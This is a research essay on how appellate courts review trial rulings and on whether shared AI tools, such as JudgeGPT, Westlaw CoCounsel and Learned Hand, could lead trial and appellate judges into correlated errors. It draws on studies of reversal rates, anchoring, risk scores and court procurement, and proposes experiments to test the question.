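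Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts*, analysed the 549 appeals that reached a conclusion. Appellate judges reversed 33.7% of jury verdicts and 27.5% of decisions by a judge sitting alone. These rates are far above the federal ones, partly because Eisenberg and Heise counted remands as reversals and partly because every case had gone through a full trial. But so few trials led to a concluded appeal that appellate judges overturned only about 2% of all trial outcomes. Neither the reversal rates on appeal nor the 2% figure measures how often trial courts err. The rates on appeal overstate error if losing parties mostly appeal the worst rulings, and the 2% figure understates it if some wrong rulings go unappealed.

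In the same data, appellate judges reversed in 41.5% of defendants' appeals but only 21.5% of plaintiffs'. Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux*, found almost the same gap, 40.9% against 21%, among 646 concluded appeals in a second survey. That survey covered 8,872 trials from 2005 in 141 counties and 40 states, and followed the appeals to the end of 2009.

Trial courts might make more mistakes in plaintiffs' favour. Defendants might also choose their appeals more carefully, although plaintiffs and defendants appealed at similar rates in 2001, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Civil Trials on Appeal Part 1*. Or appellate judges might suspect juries of sympathy for plaintiffs. Eisenberg and Heise concluded in 2009 that judges' attitudes help explain why defendants succeed more often on appeal, and in 2015 they found some support for both judges'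 attitudes and the selection of appeals as explanations. The standard of review probably matters too. A plaintiff who loses has often failed to convince the jury of the facts, which appellate judges rarely reopen, whereas a defendant who loses can look for a legal mistake in the jury instructions. The two sides can therefore have very different reversal rates even if trial courts err equally often against each.

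George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a general economic theory of this filtering in 1984. If both sides expect the same result, they have good reason to settle and save the cost of a trial. The disputes that remain are mostly close ones in which at least one side is too optimistic. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whatever share of the original disputes they deserved to win, and appellants about half of all appeals. The real rates are clearly not 50%, and Heise and Wells note that other studies have severely challenged that prediction. They add that selection can distort the figures even if the prediction is wrong.

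AI could change which appeals reach a decision before it changes any judge's work. If lawyers on both sides ask the same model about an appeal's chances, their forecasts should move closer together and more appeals should settle. The reversal rate among the remaining appeals could then rise or fall even if trial judges make as many mistakes as before.

Even when an appeal reaches the judges, they may affirm a decision that contains a mistake, because they defer to the trial court or apply the harmless-error rule. They may also refuse to consider a mistake because the lawyer did not object at the right time. Patricia Wald, a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote in 1984 that too many cases fail for this last reason, and that time pressure was partly to blame.

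### What happened when two appellate courts became overloaded

Other judges shared Wald's worry about time and suspected that heavy caseloads had made appellate courts more deferential, but the evidence was weak. Although reversal rates had fallen over decades as caseloads grew, a large increase in weak appeals would produce the same pattern. Huang found a way to separate the two explanations.

In February 2002 the U.S. Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board then began deciding cases much faster, often with one member and no written reasons, and tens of thousands of immigrants appealed to the federal appellate courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second and Ninth Circuits, whose caseloads rose by more than 40%, while the other circuits received far fewer.

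Huang studied civil appeals from trial courts rather than the immigration appeals themselves. These civil cases were unrelated to immigration but went to the same judges. If their outcomes changed in the two courts flooded with immigration appeals but not elsewhere, the extra work was the likely reason. He excluded prisoners' cases and criminal appeals because changes in the law had affected both, and he counted partial reversals and remands as reversals.

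Before the surge in immigration appeals, from 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed in about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth in about 13%. Three years into the surge, the extra caseload had lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points in each court. About 40 of every 1,000 people who brought civil appeals in those courts now lost when they would previously have won at least something. Rates in the other courts stayed fairly flat. The drop remained when Huang excluded people without lawyers, and when he also excluded cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals.

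An earlier episode supports the result. In 1998 five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant because the Senate would not confirm new judges. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and recovered after the Senate filled four of them. The judges' politics are a poor explanation, because the share appointed by Democratic presidents rose in both periods.

The study can't show whether the lost reversals would have corrected errors by the trial court. Some might have been mistakes by the appellate judges, and Huang suggests that judges with less time to think may be right to trust the trial court more. His data also contain little about each case and nothing about individual judges, so he couldn't tell whether the change came from the judges, their staff or the way the court sorted its cases.

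An appellate court's reversal rate can fall by a third without any change in the law, and the people affected may not notice. In the flooded courts, the number of civil appeals did not drop noticeably even though each appeal had become less likely to succeed. If a shared AI tool lowered reversal rates by a similar amount, litigants might keep paying for appeals for years.

AI could also raise the reversal rate. If a tool saves appellate judges hours on each case, they regain some of the time they lost to the surge, and they might use it to examine the trial court's ruling more closely. But mistakes shared by both courts would lower the rate. The two effects could cancel out, so the rate might stay the same even if appellate judges were catching more human errors and missing more of the model's.

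### Death sentences that several courts reviewed

An American death sentence usually goes through more review than any other ruling. A state appellate court hears the direct appeal, state judges can then hear challenges based on evidence outside the trial record, and federal judges can review the case after that. The errors that later judges find give some idea of what earlier judges missed.

*A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000) covers 4,578 appeals in state capital cases between 1973 and 1995. State courts threw out 47% of the death sentences because of serious errors. Federal judges then found serious error in 40% of the remaining sentences they reviewed. Combining the two stages gives an overall error rate of 68%, because 40% of the remaining 53% adds 21 percentage points to the initial 47%.

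Latzer and Cauthen (2001), in *Another Recount*, objected to this calculation because each stage's rate covers only the cases that courts reviewed at that stage, and many sentences had not got that far. Counting all the cases available for review lowers the overall figure to 52%. They also objected that the study mixes reversals of the conviction with reversals of the sentence alone, and calculated that 57% of the original death sentences still stood after retrials and new sentencing hearings. The 40% figure still describes the cases that federal judges reviewed, but Latzer and Cauthen's criticism is a reason not to apply it to other cases.

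Even so, federal judges found serious errors in many sentences that state judges had upheld. The federal judges were different people from a different court system, and nearly all of the state judges depended on voters to keep their jobs. The later reviews could also draw on different information. At the second state stage, the most common errors were that defence lawyers had failed to look for important evidence and that police or prosecutors had hidden it. An appellate judge who reads only the trial record would have trouble finding either error, and so would an AI model that summarises the same record.

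Retrials offer a rough check on whether the reversals were right. Among people whose death sentences were overturned at that second state stage, 82% received a lesser sentence when retried without the errors, and 7% turned out to be innocent of the capital crime. Some of the lighter sentences may have resulted from lost witnesses or a prosecutor's decision not to fight the case again, so the 82% probably overstates how often the first sentence was wrong.

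### Innocent people who lost their appeals

DNA testing is better evidence of error in a small group of cases, because it can show that a court convicted the wrong person. Garrett's *Judging Innocence* examined the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, between 1989 and 2007. All had been convicted of rape or murder. In about two-thirds of the cases, courts had issued written decisions on appeal or in later proceedings, so Garrett could see how judges had assessed them before the DNA results.

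Judges reversed 14% of the convictions of people later cleared by DNA tests, or 9% if death penalty cases are left out. Garrett compared the cases without the death penalty with randomly chosen cases from the same states and years, with the same charges but no DNA test. Judges reversed 10% of those, and the difference was not statistically significant. The courts were about as likely to reverse the conviction of someone now known to be innocent as that of an ordinary defendant. The comparison group may also include innocent people, but unless it includes a great many, the judges were doing little to tell the innocent from the guilty.

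The kind of mistake mostly explains this. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of the 200, and no court reversed a conviction because of a challenge to an identification. Another 16% of the 200 had falsely confessed. Half of them challenged the confession, and none succeeded. Judges often acknowledged a legal error at trial but called it harmless because the other evidence of guilt, which was also wrong, seemed strong, sometimes "overwhelming".

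Forensic evidence had helped convict 57% of the group, and some of it misled appellate judges as well as jurors. At Jimmy Ray Bromgard's trial in Montana, a specialist from the state laboratory testified that two people's head hair had a one in 100 chance of looking the same under a microscope, and that the chance was the same for pubic hair. He multiplied the two and told the jury that both would match only once in 10,000 cases. He had made up the probabilities, and nothing justified multiplying them. Montana's highest court, which had the numbers from the same expert as the trial court, repeated them in its 1993 opinion.

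Garrett's sample makes appeals look worse than they are in one respect. Innocent people freed on appeal usually didn't need a DNA test, so they aren't among the 200. The study also covers only serious crimes that left biological evidence. It provides no direct evidence about contract disputes, or about questions of law, which appellate judges review much more closely.

### Measuring the effect of AI

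The federal tables don't record whether a trial or appellate judge used AI, so comparing 2024 with 2025 can't show its effect, even after removing the pardons. A useful before-and-after study would need a dated record of which tool each court used, including the model and version. It would also need courts that adopted the tool at different times, ideally in random order, so that researchers could compare them as Huang compared the flooded courts with the others.

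Researchers could use the delay between a ruling and its appeal to test whether sharing a tool makes appellate judges miss more errors. For months after an appellate court adopts a tool, it will review rulings that trial judges made before they had it. Researchers could compare the share of errors that the same appellate judges miss in those rulings and in later ones made with the tool. If shared mistakes matter, the share should be larger in the later rulings. The comparison would be cleaner if a court gave the tool to only some trial judges at first, because appeals from both groups would then arrive over the same period.

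Counting missed errors requires reviewing rulings that the appellate court affirmed and rulings that no one appealed. Independent lawyers or retired judges would have to re-examine a random sample of both without using the tool and without knowing which judges had used it or what the appellate court had decided. At least two should read each ruling, because experts disagree about the law.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the cases are independent of one another, and researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change. They would need about 840 appeals in each group to detect a fall in the reversal rate from 11.5% to 7.5%, about the size of the change Huang found. The federal courts decide that many private civil appeals in a few months. But the reviewers would have to re-examine about 5,000 rulings in each group to distinguish 70 wrong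 rulings in 1,000 from 85, the gap between independent and half-correlated courts in the earlier example.

A cheaper design would give the same appeals to two panels of judges, one with the tool and one without, and have independent reviewers check only the cases where the panels disagree. When the panels agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't affect which panel makes more mistakes.

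## Experiments with judges: the pull of an earlier decision and of machine advice

Federal appellate courts in the United States affirm far more rulings than they reverse. Chris Guthrie and Tracey George call this the "affirmance effect" in *The Futility of Appeal* (2005), and contrast it with the U.S. Supreme Court, which typically reverses the rulings it reviews. The difference is partly because the Supreme Court chooses its cases and the lower appellate courts mostly can't. Guthrie and George also draw on psychology. People tend to prefer leaving things as they are (status quo bias) and to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing (omission bias). An appellate judge may therefore consider it worse to make a new mistake by reversing than to leave another judge's mistake in place by affirming.

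Both biases would make the second decision depend on the first even if nobody used AI. Court statistics can't isolate these biases, but an experimenter can by giving many judges the same case and varying a single detail.

### How far an irrelevant number moves a judge

Most of the relevant experiments concern anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested this on 167 federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The judges read about the same badly injured plaintiff and decided how much compensation to award. Some also read that the defendant had made a plainly hopeless request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. Judges who didn't see the request awarded $1,249,000 on average,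 and those who did awarded $882,000, or 29% less.

In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), the German researchers Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case, so that the number would look random. The dice were loaded to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled three gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled nine gave 7.8 months.

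In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Holger Spamann and colleagues gave 299 judges from seven countries up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international criminal case and set the sentence. The precedent and an arbitrary sentencing figure varied among the judges. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the arbitrary figure affected the sentences at least as much as the precedent did. They worry that a chatbot's answer could anchor a judge in the same way. Language models may resist some irrelevant influences better than people do. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* describes a comparison in which legally irrelevant factors swayed federal judges more than ChatGPT.

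The anchoring experiments show that judges are open to this kind of influence, but they don't show how strongly a reasoned ruling affects the judge who reviews it. An appellate judge has good reason to give some weight to a trial judge's ruling, but not to a roll of the dice, and choosing between two answers to a legal question is not much like choosing a number of months.

A direct test would give many appellate judges the same file and briefs, but show one group a ruling for the plaintiff and another an equally well-written ruling for the defendant. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second favoured the plaintiff, the ruling alone would have changed the result in a fifth of appeals. A third group could decide without seeing any ruling. No published experiment appears to have done this with appellate judges.

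### Language models in courts and agencies

The largest trial of a language model in a court system took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. They gave 1,197 judges a research and drafting assistant called JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searched about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. The lectures greatly increased use. Judges who had them sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 among those who received JudgeGPT with the general course.

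The researchers then compared districts with different shares of trained JudgeGPT users. Where a fifth of the judges were trained users, the court resolved about 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it otherwise would have. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%.

This is some evidence that the extra speed didn't produce obviously worse rulings. But Mehmood and colleagues can't yet know how many rulings higher courts will reverse, because appeals in Pakistan take years. Losing parties may also appeal less when mistakes are better written and harder to spot. The appeals in these figures went to other judges of the same court, some of whom may have had JudgeGPT themselves.

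The trial also compared the judges' written opinions from before and after. A GPT model was asked to choose between two opinions by the same judge. It chose the later one in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the model was grading opinions that another GPT model had helped to write, and it may have favored their style for that reason.

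Checking a file for defects is closer to what appellate judges do. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Before ruling for the company that bought the debt, a California court must check about a dozen requirements, such as whether the claim is too old. In 100 cases where the company had requested judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

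The researchers gave 66 law students real case files, with 12 cases each and up to ten minutes per case. Half the comparison came from students with an AI assistant that judged whether each requirement was met and linked to the passages it relied on. These students were right 4.9 percentage points more often and worked 25.9% faster. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer valid claims. The numbers of real defects they caught were less impressive:

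| Requirement | Defects in the files | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Request matches the complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 105 | 81 | 87 |

The totals and counts follow from the detection rates Worledge and colleagues report. Almost all the improvement came from one requirement, which involves comparing two documents. On two others, the students with AI caught slightly fewer defects. Differences of one or two cases could easily be chance. On most requirements, the students with AI were at least as accurate as the assistant alone, so they were not simply copying it. But overall accuracy doesn't measure how often they adopted the assistant's mistakes, which is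 the figure that matters most for a shared tool.

Experienced officials may gain less than students. In a randomised trial, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials liked the tool, and their work with it was better than the agency's past work. But colleagues in the trial who didn't have the tool worked just as well and as quickly. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have been misleading, because the AI didn't cause the improvement.

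The Colorado tool may also have reduced the differences between officials. That would benefit people with similar claims, since their results would depend less on who handled the file. It could be a drawback on appeal, because two officials who ask the same questions are likely to overlook the same facts.

Revising with AI can also make a good legal analysis worse. An experiment at the University of Minnesota involved about 100 second- and third-year law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. One group could use the model from the start, and the other could use it only to edit a finished analysis. *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, from the University of Minnesota Law School, reports that some students who began with stronger analyses produced weaker ones after adding the model's revisions. Proposals that judges form their own view before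 consulting AI depend on judges keeping that view afterward.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Measuring it requires cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

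An appellate judge who doubts an AI summary of the evidence may have to read hundreds of pages of transcript to check it, while checking a citation takes only a click. If judges respond to effort as those participants did, they will miss more errors in summaries of the record than in citations. The participants were not judges, however, and did not have to sign a public decision or explain it to colleagues.

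Experience with AI errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. Careful students may simply notice more fabrications, so the survey can't show that the experience changed their habits. If it did, better models could make lawyers less careful, because those who rarely see an obvious fabrication may stop looking for subtler errors. Newer models have already surpassed those used in the Pakistani and Californian trials.

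### What judges did with risk scores

Before language models, researchers mostly studied how judges responded to risk scores. The best early evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioners decide whether people who have just been arrested must pay bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave commissioners the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. This score uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and it comes with a recommendation on bail.

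Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that giving commissioners risk scores modestly shifted their decisions in the recommended direction. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% without requiring payment when they had the score and 58% when they didn't. In the full sample, the share of people arrested or cited for a new offence before their cases ended was no lower in the group with scores (28%) than in the group without (27%).

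*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the same trial. Without seeing the score, the decision-maker agreed with its recommendation in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but made the decisions no better at separating people who would reoffend or miss court from people who wouldn't. Following the score every time would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the decision-maker made.

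A larger trial followed in four Utah counties. Its conditions were more like an appeal, because the judges worked alone from paper files and heard from neither side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The Utah judges were much harsher than the score. They required cash bail when the score recommended release in 52.7% of all cases if they couldn't see the score, and in 46.1% if they could. Overall, they agreed with the score in about 42% of cases without seeing it and 48% when they saw it. The increase is nearly the same as in Dane County, although there the score was harsher than the judges.

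In both trials, seeing the recommendation changed the decision, on balance, in roughly one case in seventeen. In one large Texas county, pretrial detention fell by 8.5% after judges began to receive risk scores, but the effect lasted no more than two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this field in *Man and Machine* and found that judges often override the scores. They saw no sign of over-reliance and argue that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias.

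That reassurance probably doesn't extend to language models. A risk score is a number about a person's future behaviour, which most judges already trust their own experience to assess, and they can ignore it without spending extra time. A language model provides an argument with citations, in prose that can go straight into a ruling, and a judge who rejects it has to do the research and writing instead. The labelling experiment suggests that people let errors through when rejecting the machine's answer means more work for them.

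### When the ruling and the tool agree

Suppose an appellate judge reads a ruling that interprets a contract clause in the seller's favour, finds it persuasive and asks an AI research assistant what the clause means. The assistant gives the same interpretation and cites the same cases. The judge now seems to have two reasons to affirm, but if the trial judge used the same assistant, both may come from the same mistake.

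An appellate judge's AI tool can repeat the trial judge's reasoning even if the trial judge never used AI. The appellate judge may paste the ruling into the tool, or copy its description of the issue into the question. If the tool searches a database of court decisions, the database may already contain the ruling under appeal, or later rulings that relied on it. The tool can restate the reasoning in new words, which makes the repetition harder to recognise.

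John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li observed judges in Shenzhen, China, for *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (2024), which Nielsen and colleagues discuss. The judges first decided who should win and then asked a model for reasons. Because the model's arguments always supported their decision, the judges could easily overlook errors that favored it. An appellate judge who is inclined to affirm after reading the ruling, and then asks a model for supporting reasons, would run the same risk.

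Agreement between a ruling and a tool, like agreement between two judges, is weaker evidence that the ruling is correct when their errors are correlated. Suppose that each is wrong 10% of the time on questions with two possible answers. When they agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 8.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.8. An appellate judge who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.8 would put the risk of error at one-seventh of its true level, and would probably spend less time on the case.

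The correlation may be highest in the cases where judges most want help. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will use language models more for hard questions than for routine ones, and that models are more likely to fail on the hard ones. If they are right, a tool's average accuracy will overstate its accuracy on the questions appellate judges ask it.

A tool that disagrees with the ruling could make an appellate judge less likely to affirm. A judge who would have affirmed out of caution may look again if the tool cites a controlling case that the trial judge missed. AI could therefore weaken the affirmance effect when the tool's mistakes differ from the trial court's, and strengthen it when they match. No published experiment appears to have tested this. The anchoring experiments gave judges a number without AI advice, and participants in the AI trials didn't see an earlier ruling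 on the same question. Adding the two effects would be guesswork, because AI advice that supports the ruling may have little influence on a judge already inclined to affirm.

### An experiment with two levels of court

A direct test would need both trial and appellate judges. Researchers would first run two AI tools, A and B, on a large set of legal questions whose answers independent experts had already settled. This would identify errors that only A makes, such as treating an overruled case as good law, and others that only B makes. The researchers would build case files around these errors and give them to trial judges, half using A and half using B. Some judges would adopt their tool's errors, which would produce wrong rulings with a known cause.

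A second group of judges would then review the rulings:

| Trial judge used | Reviewer has no AI | Reviewer has A | Reviewer has B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | No AI on appeal | Same tool | Different tool |
| Tool B | No AI on appeal | Different tool | Same tool |

Using both tools at both levels matters because one may be better than the other. If every trial judge used A, a reviewer with B might catch more mistakes only because B was more accurate. With all the combinations, reviewers use each tool equally often on decisions made with the same tool and on decisions made with the other one.

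The files should also include correct rulings and rulings with human mistakes, such as a miscalculated deadline. Without correct rulings, a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. Including human mistakes would test whether a shared tool catches enough of them to make up for the mistakes it leads both judges to make. To measure the ruling's influence separately, half of the reviewers could write down a provisional answer before reading the ruling or opening the tool.

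Each reviewer should keep the same tool, or none, throughout the experiment, because a judge who has an AI assistant for only some files may use it differently from one who always has it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate this kind of problem and found that how researchers assign cases can change the effect they measure.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose reviewers with a different tool catch 60% of the wrong rulings and those with the same tool catch 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 173 reviews of wrong rulings in each group. If each judge reviewed four wrong rulings among other files, they would need about 57 judges per group, after allowing for some judges being consistently better than others at catching errors. The three groups of reviewers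 would total roughly 170 judges, fewer than the 299 that Spamann and colleagues recruited.

The most useful addition would be the losing party's brief. In a real appeal, a lawyer may point out a case that both the trial judge and the tool missed, but none of the AI trials described here included an opposing lawyer who pointed out such a case. Half of the files could contain a brief that identifies the error, and the other half a brief that attacks the ruling on other grounds. If reviewers with the same tool catch the error whenever the brief identifies it, most of the harm from a shared tool would occur in cases where the losing party has no lawyer or has one who used that tool too.

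Researchers could carry out a version of this experiment with real cases in Pakistan, where the JudgeGPT trial assigned the tool at random and judges of the same courts hear some appeals from one another's rulings. Once enough of those appeals have ended, researchers could compare results when both judges had JudgeGPT, only one did or neither did. Appeals between two judges without access will be rare, because that group has only 182 judges. But the judges with targeted training received the tool in three waves, so researchers could also compare appeals that the same judge decided before and after getting it.

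## Which AI tools trial and appellate judges use: surveys and procurement records

In the Pakistani experiment, researchers knew which judges had JudgeGPT because they had assigned it. For most other courts, the evidence comes from surveys, contracts, internal policies and press releases. A contract can show that judges have access to a tool but not whether they use it, and courts rarely publish which tool a judge used in a particular case. It is therefore much easier to show that trial and appellate judges have access to the same AI tool than that both relied on it in the same case.

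### A survey of American federal judges

The most careful survey of U.S. federal judges is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compiled a list of 1,738 active judges and randomly selected 502, about 29% of each of four types. District judges, the magistrate judges who assist them, and bankruptcy judges work mainly at the trial level, and the fourth type is appellate judges. In December 2025, the researchers emailed the selected judges a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 (22.3%) replied.

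| Type of judge | Surveyed | Replied | Had used an AI tool at work | Used one weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 20 | 10 |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 20 | 7 |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23 | 6 |
| Appellate | 51 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 502 | 112 | 69 | 25 |

The last two columns convert the published percentages into numbers of judges. The appellate figures are the totals minus the other three groups.

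All six appellate judges who replied had used AI in their work, but 45 of their colleagues didn't reply. Judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. If half of all federal appellate judges had never used AI, six picked at random would all be users only about once in 64 tries, but that calculation doesn't apply to judges who chose to answer. The answers show that some judges at both levels have used AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many appellate judges do. Jaitley and colleagues treat the appellate answers as anecdotal.

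Legal research products were more popular than general chatbots. Of the judges surveyed, 38.4% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, and about 21% had used CoCounsel, the same company's AI assistant. ChatGPT came second at 28.6%. About 15% had used Microsoft's Copilot, about 15% Google's Gemini, and about 8% the AI products of LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival. Jaitley and colleagues don't break these figures down by type of judge, so it's unclear whether the six appellate judges used the same products as the trial judges.

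Of the 69 judges who reported using an AI tool, 44 used one monthly or less, and 15 said in answer to a later question that they didn't use AI in their work. Legal research was the most common use, at 30% of judges. Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses said they drafted orders, opinions or other case documents with AI, and five said it informed their decisions.

AI can influence a ruling even if the judge doesn't use it, because law clerks, usually recent law graduates, do much of the research and drafting in American judges' offices. About 40% of judges said that people in their offices used AI for legal research. That figure is probably too low, because several judges said they didn't know what their staff used. About a fifth of judges banned AI in their offices, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge used no AI tools but received research from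 a spouse who did. An appellate judge could therefore sincerely deny using the same AI tool as the trial court while reading a memo written with its help.

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts and a partner institute, draws on interviews in late 2025 with 13 state judges in ten states, including trial judges, intermediate appellate judges and members of states' highest courts. The interviews can describe how judges think about these tools, but there are too few to show how often a trial judge and the reviewing judges use the same one.

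### The federal courts' research contracts

Federal trial and appellate judges can use the same AI research product because the judiciary buys it centrally. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel to be provided* (2025) announces a contract that covers the Supreme Court and every federal appellate, district and bankruptcy court, and lets more than 25,000 people in the judiciary use Westlaw with CoCounsel.

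The contract also covers federal public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer. In a criminal case, the trial judge, the appellate judges and the defendant's lawyer may all search with the same product and miss the same decision in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors have little reason to point it out unless it is controlling authority, which professional rules require them to disclose.

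A rival supplier, LexisNexis, has a seven-year contract to provide research services to every federal judge, with the "ability to enable access" to its AI assistant, Lexis+ AI. Legal IT Insider's *ICYMI* reports that the judiciary can now use both systems but that no adoption figures are available. It adds that such contracts have traditionally put pressure on lawyers who appear in those courts to buy the same software.

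With two suppliers, an appellate judge who knew which product the trial judge had used could check the ruling with the other. The survey suggests that the two judges would rarely use different products by chance, since nearly five times as many judges had used Westlaw's AI research as had used the LexisNexis tools.

The survey allows a rough estimate of how often trial and appellate judges used the same tool in late 2025. It found that 13.4% of judges used Westlaw's AI research weekly or daily. If appellate judges used it at the same rate and each judge's use was independent of the others', the trial judge and at least one of three appellate judges would both be regular users in about 5% of appeals. Counting everyone who had ever tried it raises the figure to 29%. The 5% estimate leaves out law clerks and CoCounsel, while the 29% estimate includes people who tried the tool once and may never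 have used it on a real case. Both are probably out of date, because they describe judges' habits a year ago and the contract lets many more people start using the tool.

Sharing the database itself is older and much more common than sharing the AI. The AI adds an answer, which may leave out a case that a judge scrolling through the database's search results would have seen.

The federal courts have no common approach beyond these contracts. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, says in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". This is inefficient, but it may keep courts from all adopting the same general-purpose model. Rodriguez is working towards an AI tool for courts in western Texas that other federal courts could later adopt. If the appellate court that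 reviews the western Texas courts adopted it, trial and appellate judges there would share another system.

Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, write that most judges can now avoid the most advanced models, try them through a personal account, or rely on the AI that comes with legal research platforms. Trial and appellate judges are most likely to share the AI in the research platforms, because the judiciary buys those for everyone. Ho and Martin would prefer a secure system in which judges can compare models from several companies. Stanford University runs one for nearly 40,000 students and staff, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. At that price, a court system could afford to offer its appellate judges a different model from the one its trial judges use, although judges who are free to choose might all pick the same one.

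### Learned Hand in Michigan and California

Learned Hand, a company named after the federal appellate judge, sells an AI assistant for courts. Its customers include both trial and appellate courts, so a trial judge and the judges reviewing the case on appeal could both be using it.

Learned Hand began supplying its AI tool to staff of the Michigan Supreme Court under a contract announced in August 2025, according to the company (Learned Hand, 2025). In a pilot before the contract, users compared the tool's output with the court's work in past cases. This is a sensible test of whether the tool would be useful to staff, but a tool that repeated a legal mistake in the court's earlier work would have scored well.

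LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that two large California trial courts then began testing the product in 2026. The Los Angeles court has a contract worth about $314,000. Six of its judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which judges may change after hearing argument. In Riverside County's $10,000 pilot, seven court attorneys mainly draft research memos for judges.

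It isn't clear how much the Los Angeles pilot has affected real cases. A spokesperson for the court said the testing used motions that judges had already decided, and that the court was months or years from putting the tool into service. But the contract allows tests on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether the people suing there knew about the testing.

In March 2026, Learned Hand listed its customers as the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states. Stanford Law School's biography of the founder, *Shlomo Klapper*, mentions "courts in ten states" with a combined population of over 20 million. Neither source names the ten states, so there is no public evidence that any state has the tool in both its trial and appellate courts. Michigan could be one of the ten. Even if it is, most Michigan appeals go to an intermediate court before they can reach the Supreme Court, and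 neither source mentions that court.

California appeals usually go to the state's Court of Appeal, which also isn't among the company's announced customers. Appeals in smaller civil cases and misdemeanours instead go to a special division of the same superior court. If Los Angeles extended Learned Hand to that division's judges, the court could use it at both the trial and appellate levels under one contract.

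The Los Angeles contract permits use of the tool on motions to suppress evidence, which judges decide before trial, and on requests by convicted people for relief after trial. A court that used the tool for both could use it to help assess a conviction that the tool had helped produce. One Los Angeles judge worried that judges would stay too close to the tool's proposed answer to a request for relief, much like the judges in the anchoring experiments. The court says it has not begun using the tool in criminal cases and will not do so until its leaders are comfortable with it.

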